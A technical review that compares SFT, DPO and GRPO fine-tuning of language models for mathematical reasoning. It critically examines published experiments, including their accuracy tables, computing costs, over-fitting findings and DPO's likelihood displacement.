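The algebra is correct but proves less than the subtitle suggests. Weighted sums of the same pairwise differences can point in quite different directions if their positive weights differ. Wu and colleagues' definition of a contrastive loss is also broad enough to include almost any method that makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely.

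In one case, DPO's update matches that of GRPO with two rollouts, apart from a constant and the treatment of length. This happens when the current model has just generated the pair and is also DPO's reference, so the margin is zero and DPO's multiplier is β/2. The updates differ after that because DPO's multiplier depends on the margin over the reference, while GRPO's depends on how often the current model succeeds. Because GRPO keeps sampling from the current model, its expected update before clipping is also a rescaled gradient of accuracy on each problem, which is not true of DPO on fixed pairs.

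The equivalence is even less informative about drift. Wu and colleagues leave GRPO's KL term out of the analysis because they consider it mainly a regulariser that does not change the core of the optimisation. DPO's reference model can't be left out in this way, because it is part of the multiplier. GRPO's rollouts would also reveal the policy that moved most of its probability to the mistake V, but offline DPO's pairs would not.

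Their experiments test whether two rollouts per problem are enough, as they should be if the contrast between right and wrong answers is what matters. Averaged over many updates, the advantage is 1 − s for a correct answer and −s for a wrong one, where s is now the model's true success rate, even though the average of only two rewards seems a poor baseline. GRPO gives the same values with large groups when it skips the division by the standard deviation.

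The experiments trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small distilled DeepSeek model using GRPO with groups of 2 and of 16 rollouts, for the same number of passes through the data. The smaller groups used 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time, and reached 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH, mean accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.2% to 75.2% with two rollouts and to 75.9% with sixteen. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, where the DeepSeek model's pass@32 was 46.8% with two rollouts and 56.4% with sixteen. The two-rollout runs also used a learning rate eight times as high, to offset their larger batches of problems. None of the runs used DPO, so the results support using small groups in GRPO but don't show whether DPO would have produced the same model.

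## Head-to-head experiments on mathematical accuracy

Li made the broadest comparison of the three methods, with about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. All runs used the same code, optimiser and learning rate. Li trained the models on GSM8K and tested them on it with strict answer extraction. The study included three versions of GRPO, and the table shows the one that computes its loss token by token. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B) and scores in per cent.

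| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | not run |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | not run |

With the 1.5B model, GRPO scored 3.6 points above SFT and 8.9 above DPO. Each figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the order. With the 0.5B model, GRPO did slightly worse than the other two. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solves enough problems on its own for GRPO to build on its successes.

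SFT was ahead of DPO at 1.5B, but DPO led by 7.4 points at 7B. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, scored well below both at 1.5B (38.7%) and above both at 7B (85.8%). Li did not run GRPO at 3B or 7B because it needed two GPUs per run, so the study does not test whether GRPO keeps its lead in larger models.

The 7B results for SFT, DPO and SimPO also come from one distinct run per method. Li repeated each run with a second random seed, but the software never passed the seed to the component that orders the training data, so the repeats were identical to the originals. Li then fixed the fault and reran the 1.5B models and some of the 3B ones, but not the 7B ones. Five DPO runs at 1.5B had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If runs vary about as much at 7B, the gap between DPO and SFT is probably real, but SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO may not be.

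Accuracy varied more among versions of GRPO than between GRPO and DPO. At 1.5B parameters, GSPO, a version that works with whole responses instead of tokens, scored 39.6%, while CISPO, another version, broke down during training and scored 5.2%.

### Answer format and the ranking of the methods

Under strict extraction, a model can gain points by learning to write its answer in the prescribed form. Li also published flexible scores for the 7B models, and they change the ranking:

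| Method at 7B | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible extraction at 7B, DPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7, and SimPO falls from first place to just above SFT. SimPO's first place therefore depends on answer format. Most of its rise with model size remains, because its flexible score at 1.5B was only 43.1%. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal. The study gives no flexible score for the untrained 7B model, so it doesn't show how much any method improved the model's mathematical ability.

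At 3B, where the untrained score is available, DPO had the same effect as SFT. It raised the strict score but lowered the flexible one by 20 points, to 42.9%.

Li attributes the change in ranking between 3B and 7B to model size. LoRA could also explain it, because Li used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model, for all the 7B runs. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B and found a difference of 0.3 points for SFT and 1.6 for DPO. But the 3B scores mostly reflect format, so this is a weak test of how LoRA affects reasoning. Li also cites DPO's 68-point rise from 3B to 7B as an effect of size. The untrained model's score rises by 65 points over the same step, so very little of that increase comes from DPO.

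The baseline of 31.2% at 1.5B also looks too low. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang et al., 2025) reports 58.8% on the same test for the pretrained-only 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model, slightly higher than Li's best trained model of that size. The two studies used different versions of the model and probably different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, part of the 18 to 27 points that the three methods added in Li's 1.5B runs probably came from the models learning to answer in the way the test requires.

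### Loss and data in Li's comparison

Li trained the SFT and DPO models on different data, so SFT's 5-point lead over DPO at 1.5B parameters could come from the gold solutions rather than the loss function.

In another experiment, Li trained 1.5B models with DPO and 19 related losses, five runs each. ORPO, which adds a preference term to an SFT loss, averaged 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO on the same kind of pairs and 54.4% for SFT on the gold solutions. These results weakly suggest that SFT's advantage at that size did not depend on the gold solutions. SFT on the preferred responses alone would have tested this more directly.

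None of the 19 alternatives beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons, and Li concludes that changing the loss gains only about one point. The experiment was too small to support that figure. Even ORPO's 4-point lead was not significant, so a real improvement of two or three points would almost certainly have gone undetected.

Li then tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH. SFT scored 27.0%, GRPO 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. The five models' scores spanned 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 on GSM8K. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points, so these scores can't rank the methods. Li reads the result as evidence that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. However, all five models had trained on GSM8K, so the result shows how well training on grade-school problems transfers to competition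 problems, not whether the methods would perform equally if trained on MATH. The study also lists no MATH score for the untrained model, so all five methods may have raised accuracy, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Scores also hardly changed on three general benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). At 1.5B, the average was 59.3% before training, 59.1% after SFT, 59.2% after DPO and 59.5% after GRPO. At 7B, it was 68.9% before training, 68.8% after SFT and 68.7% after DPO. Li found no meaningful forgetting with any method, but the training was mild, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The evaluation software also scores these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at writing its own answers.

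### How fresh the responses need to be

GRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO in Li's 1.5B runs could come from the loss or from the age of the responses, because the GRPO model learned from new responses throughout training and the DPO model learned from old ones. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied the age of the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model, on 261,440 NuminaMath problems, after removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems.

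The synchronisation interval s is the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model, and it controls how out of date the responses can become. With 64 problems in each batch and s = 100, the generator answers 6,400 problems before its next refresh, and the last responses come from a model almost 100 updates behind the one being trained.

| Training | s | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
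|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the generator added 3.5 to 5.2 points on MATH-500 over offline DPO, and about 3 points on the larger NuminaMath test. Neither the frequency of refreshes nor the switch from online DPO to GRPO made a consistent difference. The group measured error by repeatedly sampling answers from a finished model, which leaves out variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two between the refreshed methods mean little.

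In the mathematics runs, each refresh also replaced DPO's reference model with the current model. When s is 1, the reference is therefore always identical to the model about to be updated, and the margin in the DPO loss is always zero. DPO's update then has the same form as that of GRPO with two rollouts, which makes the match between online DPO and GRPO less surprising. The run with s = 100 is a better test of the DPO loss because the margin can grow for up to 100 updates, and that run did just as well.

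The moving reference also complicates the comparison with offline DPO, whose reference stayed fixed at the starting model. The refreshed runs had newer responses and a newer reference, so the difference of 3.5 to 5.2 points reflects both changes. Lanchantin and colleagues tried online DPO with a fixed reference, which is supposed to hold the model near its starting point, but the responses became extremely short and the reward fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, so the training pairs tended to favour short answers, and an unstable run could push this preference to an extreme.

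Several changes to the loss had little effect. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response did not help, and the researchers' explanation is that the probability of preferred responses had not fallen much anyway. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one did no better than picking one random pair. GRPO's group size made more difference. MATH-500 accuracy was 55.7% with 4 responses per problem, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12. Li's GRPO runs used 4 responses per problem.

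The group repeated the comparison on everyday chat requests, with a learned reward model in place of the answer checker. Refreshed DPO and GRPO again did much better than offline DPO. Online DPO on chat requests alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 12 points, to 35.0%. Training on mathematics alone raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 27.8 to 34.9.

### SFT on the model's own correct answers

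SFT can also use fresh responses. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of online rejection sampling. In each round, the current model generates four responses to each of 1,024 NuminaMath problems, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the SFT loss. A variant, RAFT++, adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping. The paper also tests iterative DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the latest model between rounds of training.

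The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained on mathematical text. The problems in Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the last two columns in the table, are harder than most of those in MATH-500.

| Training | Mean of the three tests | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 |
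| RAFT | 52.3 | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 |

RAFT++ differs from GRPO mainly by ignoring wrong answers, and it finished only 0.2 points behind. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it finished 0.8 points behind, averaging 27.6% to GRPO's 28.4%. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed as its responses became less varied. Xiong and colleagues think that wrong answers help mainly by keeping the model exploring.

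Training on problems with only wrong responses can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues tested Reinforce, a simple policy-gradient method that gives correct responses a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, without comparing them to a group average. If every response to a problem is wrong, Reinforce makes them all less likely but has no correct response to make more likely. Dropping such problems gave the largest improvement of any change they tried, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation gave almost none. GRPO skips these problems automatically because all their advantages are zero.

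In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO scored lowest of the trained models, averaging 7.5 points below GRPO. Most of that gap came from Minerva Math, where DPO was 14 points behind, compared with 5 on MATH-500. Iterative DPO refreshes its data less often than GRPO, and they ran it with separate code from an earlier project, so it is unclear whether the loss, the refresh schedule or the software caused the gap. Online DPO, however, matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

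Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much wider gap between GRPO and SFT when the SFT data came from the base model. The synthetic test problems required filtering and transforming a range of integers in several steps, then computing a result such as a count, sum or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained-only model, with LoRA on sets of at most 100 problems. For SFT, the base model generated 192 responses to each problem and a program kept the correct ones. GRPO generated the same total of 19,200 responses over 300 updates, except in one comparison on 73 problems, where it had more responses than SFT. Chaudhry tried nine hyperparameter settings for SFT on each training set and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain the gap.

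On 300 new problems, the untrained model scored 67.3%. After training on a mixture of easy and hard problems, the SFT model scored 69.6% and the GRPO model 78.8%. GRPO beat SFT by 8 to 11 points on all three training sets. On the hardest third of the test, the untrained model solved 29.0% of problems, the SFT models 23% to 30% and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. These hard problems accounted for most of GRPO's gain over the untrained model, making up 85% of the gain with the mixed training set, 76% with a 73-problem set and 56% with a set of easy problems.

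The composition of the SFT data partly explains this. The untrained model rarely solves hard problems, so only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the mixed set came from them. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of responses per problem might have narrowed the gap.

Chaudhry also tested whether resampling would help by running three rounds of SFT, with the second and third using new responses from the latest model. On the 73-problem set, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO's 77.8%. Re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change its score by 2.3 points, which is not much less than this 3.2-point gain.

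The much smaller gap in Xiong and colleagues' experiments is consistent with the idea that SFT needs frequent resampling to keep up with GRPO, since their RAFT runs sampled new responses in every round. But those runs also used about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's models trained repeatedly on the same 100 or fewer. Running SFT in Chaudhry's setting with new responses at every update would show how much of the remaining gap comes from learning from wrong answers, but nobody has yet done this.

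One of Chaudhry's control runs rewarded any response that clearly stated a final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, compared with 51% to 54% after SFT and 70% to 77% after GRPO, so the control achieved at least half of GRPO's gain. When the model always chose the most probable next token, accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.7%. Another control gave random rewards, and accuracy with the most probable tokens fell to 47.7%. Each control was run only once. Xiong and colleagues also scored randomly sampled responses, at the same temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is). A similar effect of format may therefore explain part of the 35 or more points that each of their methods gained on MATH-500.

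### SFT on solutions from people and larger models

Huang, Li and colleagues compared RL with SFT on two sets of solutions, one written by humans and one by another model. They trained Qwen 2.5 base models on 12,000 MATH problems. The instruction-tuned 7B Qwen 2.5 model generated the second set of solutions, and a program removed those with wrong answers, which left 8,955 examples. The RL method was DASH, the group's faster version of GRPO. It generates responses in large batches, makes one update per batch, and skips responses whose advantage is close to zero.

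| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 48.0 | 58.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | 8.0 | 17.2 | 24.0 |
| SFT on the 7B model's solutions | 24.0 | 46.2 | 53.0 |
| DASH | 27.2 | 54.0 | 64.6 |

On MATH-500, SFT on human solutions cut accuracy by more than half at every model size. SFT on the larger model's solutions was far less harmful but brought no clear gain, and lowered the 3B model's score by almost 6 points. DASH raised scores by 4.6 to 6 points. With 500 test problems, a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the RL gains from DASH are modest but consistent.

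Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that people leave out intermediate steps that small models need. A model that learns to write such solutions stops writing out the steps it relied on. This would also explain why solutions from another Qwen model were less harmful, since they spell out more steps and are closer to the student's own style.

The learning rate is another possible cause of the collapse. SFT ran at 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for DASH, and the group did no extensive tuning. Li's SFT runs, also on supplied solutions, used a rate twenty times lower and had no such collapse at 1.5B. The two studies also differ in starting model, training problems and answer extraction, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but running SFT on the human solutions at several rates would.

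The group also tested the models on GSM8K, which none of them had trained on. RL on MATH left GSM8K accuracy about where it was, while SFT on human solutions reduced it by 23 to 35 points. The group reported that DASH improved accuracy there too, but compared with the untrained models, it changed the score by +0.8 points at 0.5B, 0 at 1.5B and −1.4 at 3B.

### DPO and GRPO up to 14 billion parameters

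In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14B parameters, twice the size of Li's largest. They trained the models with LoRA and stored them at 4-bit precision to save memory. The DPO models were trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on 1,200 ready-made preference pairs for GSM8K problems. The GRPO models were trained for one epoch on about 15% of the GSM8K training set, with rewards for both format and correct answers. The table shows accuracy on 200 GSM8K test questions.

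| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.5 | 16.5 | 43.5 | 74.0 |
| GRPO | 25.0 | 5.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 |

At 14B, GRPO's lead is three questions out of 200. Its only large lead is at 7B, where it scored 28.5 points higher than DPO, but the study did not test the untrained models, so it cannot show whether GRPO helped or DPO hurt. Other work suggests that DPO hurt, since Li measured 75.8% for the untrained 7B model, well above the study's DPO score. However, Li also measured 83.9% after DPO, 40 points higher than the study did. Li's prompts, numerical precision and answer extraction may all have been different, but such a large disagreement about the same method, model and benchmark shows that a single accuracy figure is weak evidence about a training method.

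Both methods also scored worse at 3B than at 1.5B. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to hyperparameters poorly suited to the 3B model. Li's results offer a simpler explanation based on answer formatting. The untrained 3B model also scored very badly there under strict extraction, although most of its responses contained the right number. If Mohammadi and colleagues' scoring required a particular format, the same weakness could have caused the lower 3B scores.

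The study focused mainly on faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. It used two automatic measures, each scored from 0 to 1. For the first, a separate model judged whether the reasoning logically implied the reference explanation. At 14B, GRPO scored 0.49 and DPO 0.31, and the gap was about as large at 1.5B. For the second, Google's Gemma 3 27B rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. GRPO scored 0.75 and DPO 0.58 at 14B, with almost no difference at 1.5B.

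Neither measure tests faithfulness in that sense. A model could reach an answer by a shortcut, write a coherent explanation that agrees with the reference, and score well on both. A direct test is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether it changes the answer and whether the written reasoning mentions it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe such tests in their introduction but did not run one. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the GRPO models' explanations were clearer and closer to the reference solutions. The GRPO rewards for a clearly marked working section may have contributed.

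### Accuracy and KL divergence together

No study seems to report both accuracy and KL divergence for all three methods under one protocol. Xiong and colleagues come closest. They report accuracy for a form of SFT, for DPO and for GRPO, but plot KL divergence from the starting model only for RAFT++ and GRPO. Early in training, RAFT++ moved away from the starting model faster than GRPO did, and its accuracy also rose faster. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares SFT and RL models and reports lower KL for the RL models, but does not cover DPO.

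When different models are trained with the same method, those that drift more are not necessarily more accurate. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning had the highest GSM8K accuracy of the three models compared, but a lower KL than the other two, possibly because it had less to learn. Since the starting model may affect drift in this way, a comparison of drift between SFT, DPO and GRPO has to start all three from the same model.

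### Computing cost

Li's study gives training costs for all three methods on the same type of GPU, an Nvidia H100. The figures are GPU-hours per run.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 6.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 5.5 | 6.0 | not run |

On the 1.5B model, GRPO used about 12 times as much GPU time as SFT and 8 times as much as DPO. Each percentage point gained on GSM8K took 0.10 GPU-hours with GRPO, 0.018 with DPO and 0.010 with SFT. The GRPO run on the 0.5B model took longer than the one on the 1.5B model, so these ratios are rough.

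DPO takes more compute than SFT because each example has two responses and the reference model must score both. The difference can be larger than in Li's runs. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of a non-mathematical task, estimated 11 hours for SFT and 33 hours for DPO on one H100, and used four H100s for GRPO.

GRPO is slow mainly because the model has to generate text throughout training, and much of the time this takes depends on the software. Huang, Li and colleagues needed 38.9 hours to train the 0.5B model with a standard GRPO program and 6.6 hours with DASH, on the same six GPUs. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 27.6% with the standard program and 27.2% with DASH. Nearly all the time saved came from generating responses in large batches.

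SFT and DPO take little compute when someone else has already produced the data, but more when the model must generate its own. Chaudhry's SFT and GRPO runs on the mixed problem set each used 19,200 generated responses, and Li's budget has no separate entry for generating the DPO pairs. Semi-online DPO still has a practical advantage over GRPO, because the generator can answer all the problems between two refreshes of its parameters in parallel. This may not reduce accuracy, since s = 100 matched s = 1 in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. In their chat experiments, however, training with s = 100 was too unstable to use.

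### Differences that hold across the studies

The best-supported difference is between training on fresh responses and training on a fixed set. It appears even when the loss is the same, in Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs and, more weakly, in Chaudhry's repeated SFT. It is also consistent with GRPO's lead over offline DPO in Li's 1.5B models. The choice of loss seems to matter less when the responses are fresh. GRPO matched online DPO in one study and beat RAFT++ by less than a point in another, although iterative DPO did worse for reasons that remain unexplained.

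GRPO also did better than SFT trained on solutions from outside the model, in Li's 1.5B runs and at all three sizes in Huang, Li and colleagues' study. The size of that advantage is uncertain because it depends on the learning rate and on who wrote the solutions. Neither SFT nor DPO was consistently better than the other. SFT led at 1.5B in Li's study and DPO led at 7B, with different data for each method. None of these comparisons trained both GRPO and SFT on a model larger than 7B, so they are weak evidence about the models companies now release.

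GRPO's advantage also depends on the starting model producing some good responses to reinforce. Li's 0.5B result suggests this, and a task outside mathematics shows it more clearly. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. DPO gave the largest improvement, SFT a moderate one and GRPO only a small one. The models rarely gave the desired answer during GRPO training, so there was little for the reward to reinforce, whereas the SFT and DPO data already contained it.

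## Over-fitting in each method

In research on these methods, "over-fitting" can mean three different problems:

- A model may memorise solutions. It then does well on problems like those in its training data and badly when the numbers, wording or rules change.
- A model may fit its training pairs or its reward without becoming more accurate. The DPO loss falls, or the GRPO reward rises, while accuracy on new problems stays level or drops.
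- A model may narrow to a few kinds of answer. Its responses lose entropy, and pass@k at large k stalls or falls even as pass@1 rises.

Researchers have looked for memorisation mostly in SFT, for a misleading loss mostly in DPO, and for narrowing mostly in GRPO.

### SFT and rules the model has not seen

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that SFT memorises. Its main task was a card game called GeneralPoints, in which the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated this rule. A second task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

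Llama-3.2-Vision-11B received some initial SFT, followed by either more SFT or RL, with equal computation for each. The table shows the success rate for the card game and the per-step accuracy for navigation, both under the unseen rules.

| Task | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
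| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT hurt performance in all four cases, while RL's gains on the card game were small. The RL algorithm was PPO, not GRPO, and the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With ten rounds of checking, RL added 6.0 points on the text card game under the unseen rule, but with a single round it added only 0.5. RL also failed when the researchers skipped the initial SFT, because the untrained model gave rambling responses that the checker could not score.

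Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, proposed a simpler explanation for SFT's failure. The training prompts always stated the same rule, so the model could ignore it without scoring lower. To test this, they built a fake version of the game in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring still used the old one. After SFT on answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 68% of the time in the fake game and 71% in the ordinary one. It could still play the game but was ignoring the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B did not behave this way on the card game, so the explanation does not cover every model.

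Lin and colleagues then varied the rules in the training prompts, replaced the bare answers with worked solutions, or did both. They also trained a model with GRPO after a short warm-up of SFT. These are the success rates for the Llama model:

| Training | Trained rule | Face cards all 7 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied rules | 82 | 72 | 6 | 0 |
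| SFT, worked solutions | 96 | 93 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, worked solutions, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| GRPO | 92 | 83 | 76 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues emphasize the unvarying prompts, but their results suggest that the missing reasoning matters more. Training on varied rules was enough when the face cards counted as 7. But on the rule Chu and colleagues tested, which introduces numbers above 10 that never occurred in training, varied rules alone reached only 6%, while worked solutions alone reached 86%.

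The worked solutions came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on the same game, so SFT may have passed on some of what that model learned through RL. Lin and colleagues also used these same tests to choose which checkpoint to report for each method, which inflates all the scores. GRPO kept a clear lead with five cards.

Over-fitting also depends on when training stops. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) evaluated the Llama model on the card game at successive checkpoints. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its accuracy on the unseen rule improved until about checkpoint 140. That accuracy then declined, while loss and accuracy on new deals under the trained rule kept improving. The usual validation loss alone would therefore not have revealed the decline.

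RL could restore much of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the trained rule. It rarely beat the early SFT peak. Jin and colleagues used PPO for the main runs and saw a similar pattern with GRPO on Qwen. Their result weakens the claim that RL creates new ability in this game. Early stopping is hard to use as a remedy because finding the peak requires testing the model on the rule it is not supposed to have seen.

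### SFT on longer worked solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training time for ordinary mathematics. They trained models that had only been pretrained for eight epochs on about 20,000 problems, with long solutions that included the larger model's exploratory reasoning. Some mathematics scores fell at first, then recovered and kept rising. Scores on other tasks fell further and recovered more slowly, so a short run could make SFT look worse than it is.

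In a test of how much training is too much, sixteen epochs did no harm under the standard schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate. Mathematics scores fell only when the learning rate was doubled to 10⁻⁴ and held constant for all sixteen epochs.

Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples improved accuracy. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. If the model had mainly been memorising solutions, training on the smaller set should have given the lower score.

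The type of solution made more difference than the number of problems. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| SFT data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 |
| Final write-ups only | 82.4 | 17.0 |
| Long solutions with full reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 41.7 |

Countdown, the game in the last row, resembles the card game in which Chu and colleagues saw SFT fail, but SFT on long Countdown solutions nearly tripled accuracy on a competition that the training data did not cover. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking results and backing out of dead ends. The effect depends on the starting model. The same data raised InternLM2.5-20B's MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

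These experiments varied only SFT, so they show that it can generalise but not whether it matches RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.7% to 50.9%. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well on the same benchmarks, averaging 51.3% with solutions from the GRPO-trained model and 50.3% with solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B.

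GRPO led on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues attributed this to the amount of training data, because GRPO had learned from eight responses per problem and SFT from one. Increasing the SFT set from about 15,000 responses to 138,000 closed the gap, even though about 98,000 of the larger set's responses had wrong final answers. These responses may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

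The best SFT data in that experiment was a mixture in which 90% of the responses came from the GRPO-trained model. The result separates the effect of the SFT loss from the effect of the data usually used with it, but it doesn't remove the need for RL, which produced the model that wrote most of the responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, seems to conflict with this result because it concludes that the quality and structure of solutions matter more than their number. The two could both be true if extra responses help mainly by adding rarer methods. Hou and colleagues had a model label the method in each response and found that larger sets contained more of the uncommon methods.

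Some evidence still favours RL when the data budget is fixed. *EvoLM* (2025) divided 100,000 examples between SFT and RL in different proportions. Allocating more examples to SFT gave the best scores on tasks similar to the training data, while allocating more to RL gave better scores on other tasks.

### How DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer

DPO's loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to write the preferred solution. Suppose after some training the log-ratio to the reference model is −2 for the preferred solution and −6 for the rejected one. The margin is 4, and with β at 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start. But the preferred solution is now only exp(−2) = 0.135 times as likely as it was at the start.

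If the preferred response began at 30% and the rejected one at 40%, they are now at 4.1% and 0.1%. The remaining 95.8% belongs to other responses, which the loss does not measure. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability.

It happens because one set of parameters produces both responses. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, and to a first approximation it changes the log-probabilities by

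- preferred: step × (g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻)
- rejected: step × (g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻)

In DPO, a gradient step can make both responses less likely while still lowering the loss. Let g⁺ and g⁻ denote the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If g⁺·g⁺ = 1, g⁻·g⁻ = 2 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.2, then to first order the preferred log-probability falls by 0.2 times the step size and the rejected one by 0.8 times, so the margin between them grows by 0.6 times the step size. This growth always equals the squared length of g⁺ − g⁻ times the step size, so a small enough step lowers the loss whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely.

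The overlap g⁺·g⁻ tends to be large when the responses are alike, as is common in mathematics. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that some pairs in mathematical preference data differ by a single token. For example, two solutions might match except that one contains 3 × 4 = 12 and the other contains 3 × 4 = 13. The tokens before the error have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel out of the margin. After the error, DPO raises the probability of each word in the correct solution and lowers the probability of the same word in the incorrect one, although the contexts are almost identical.

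Pairs of very similar solutions also make β hard to choose. In an example from the same paper, the gap between two such solutions can reach at most 1.2. With β at 0.1, the DPO weight then falls from 0.50 to only 0.47, so training keeps lowering the rejected solution's probability almost as strongly as at the start. A larger β would reduce the weight on these pairs further, but it would stop training too early on pairs that differ more.

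*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that if a checker always prefers the correct solution, the DPO optimum gives the rejected solution zero probability, whatever the value of β. Wrong solutions usually contain many correct steps, and pushing the probability of the whole solution towards zero can make those steps less likely as well.

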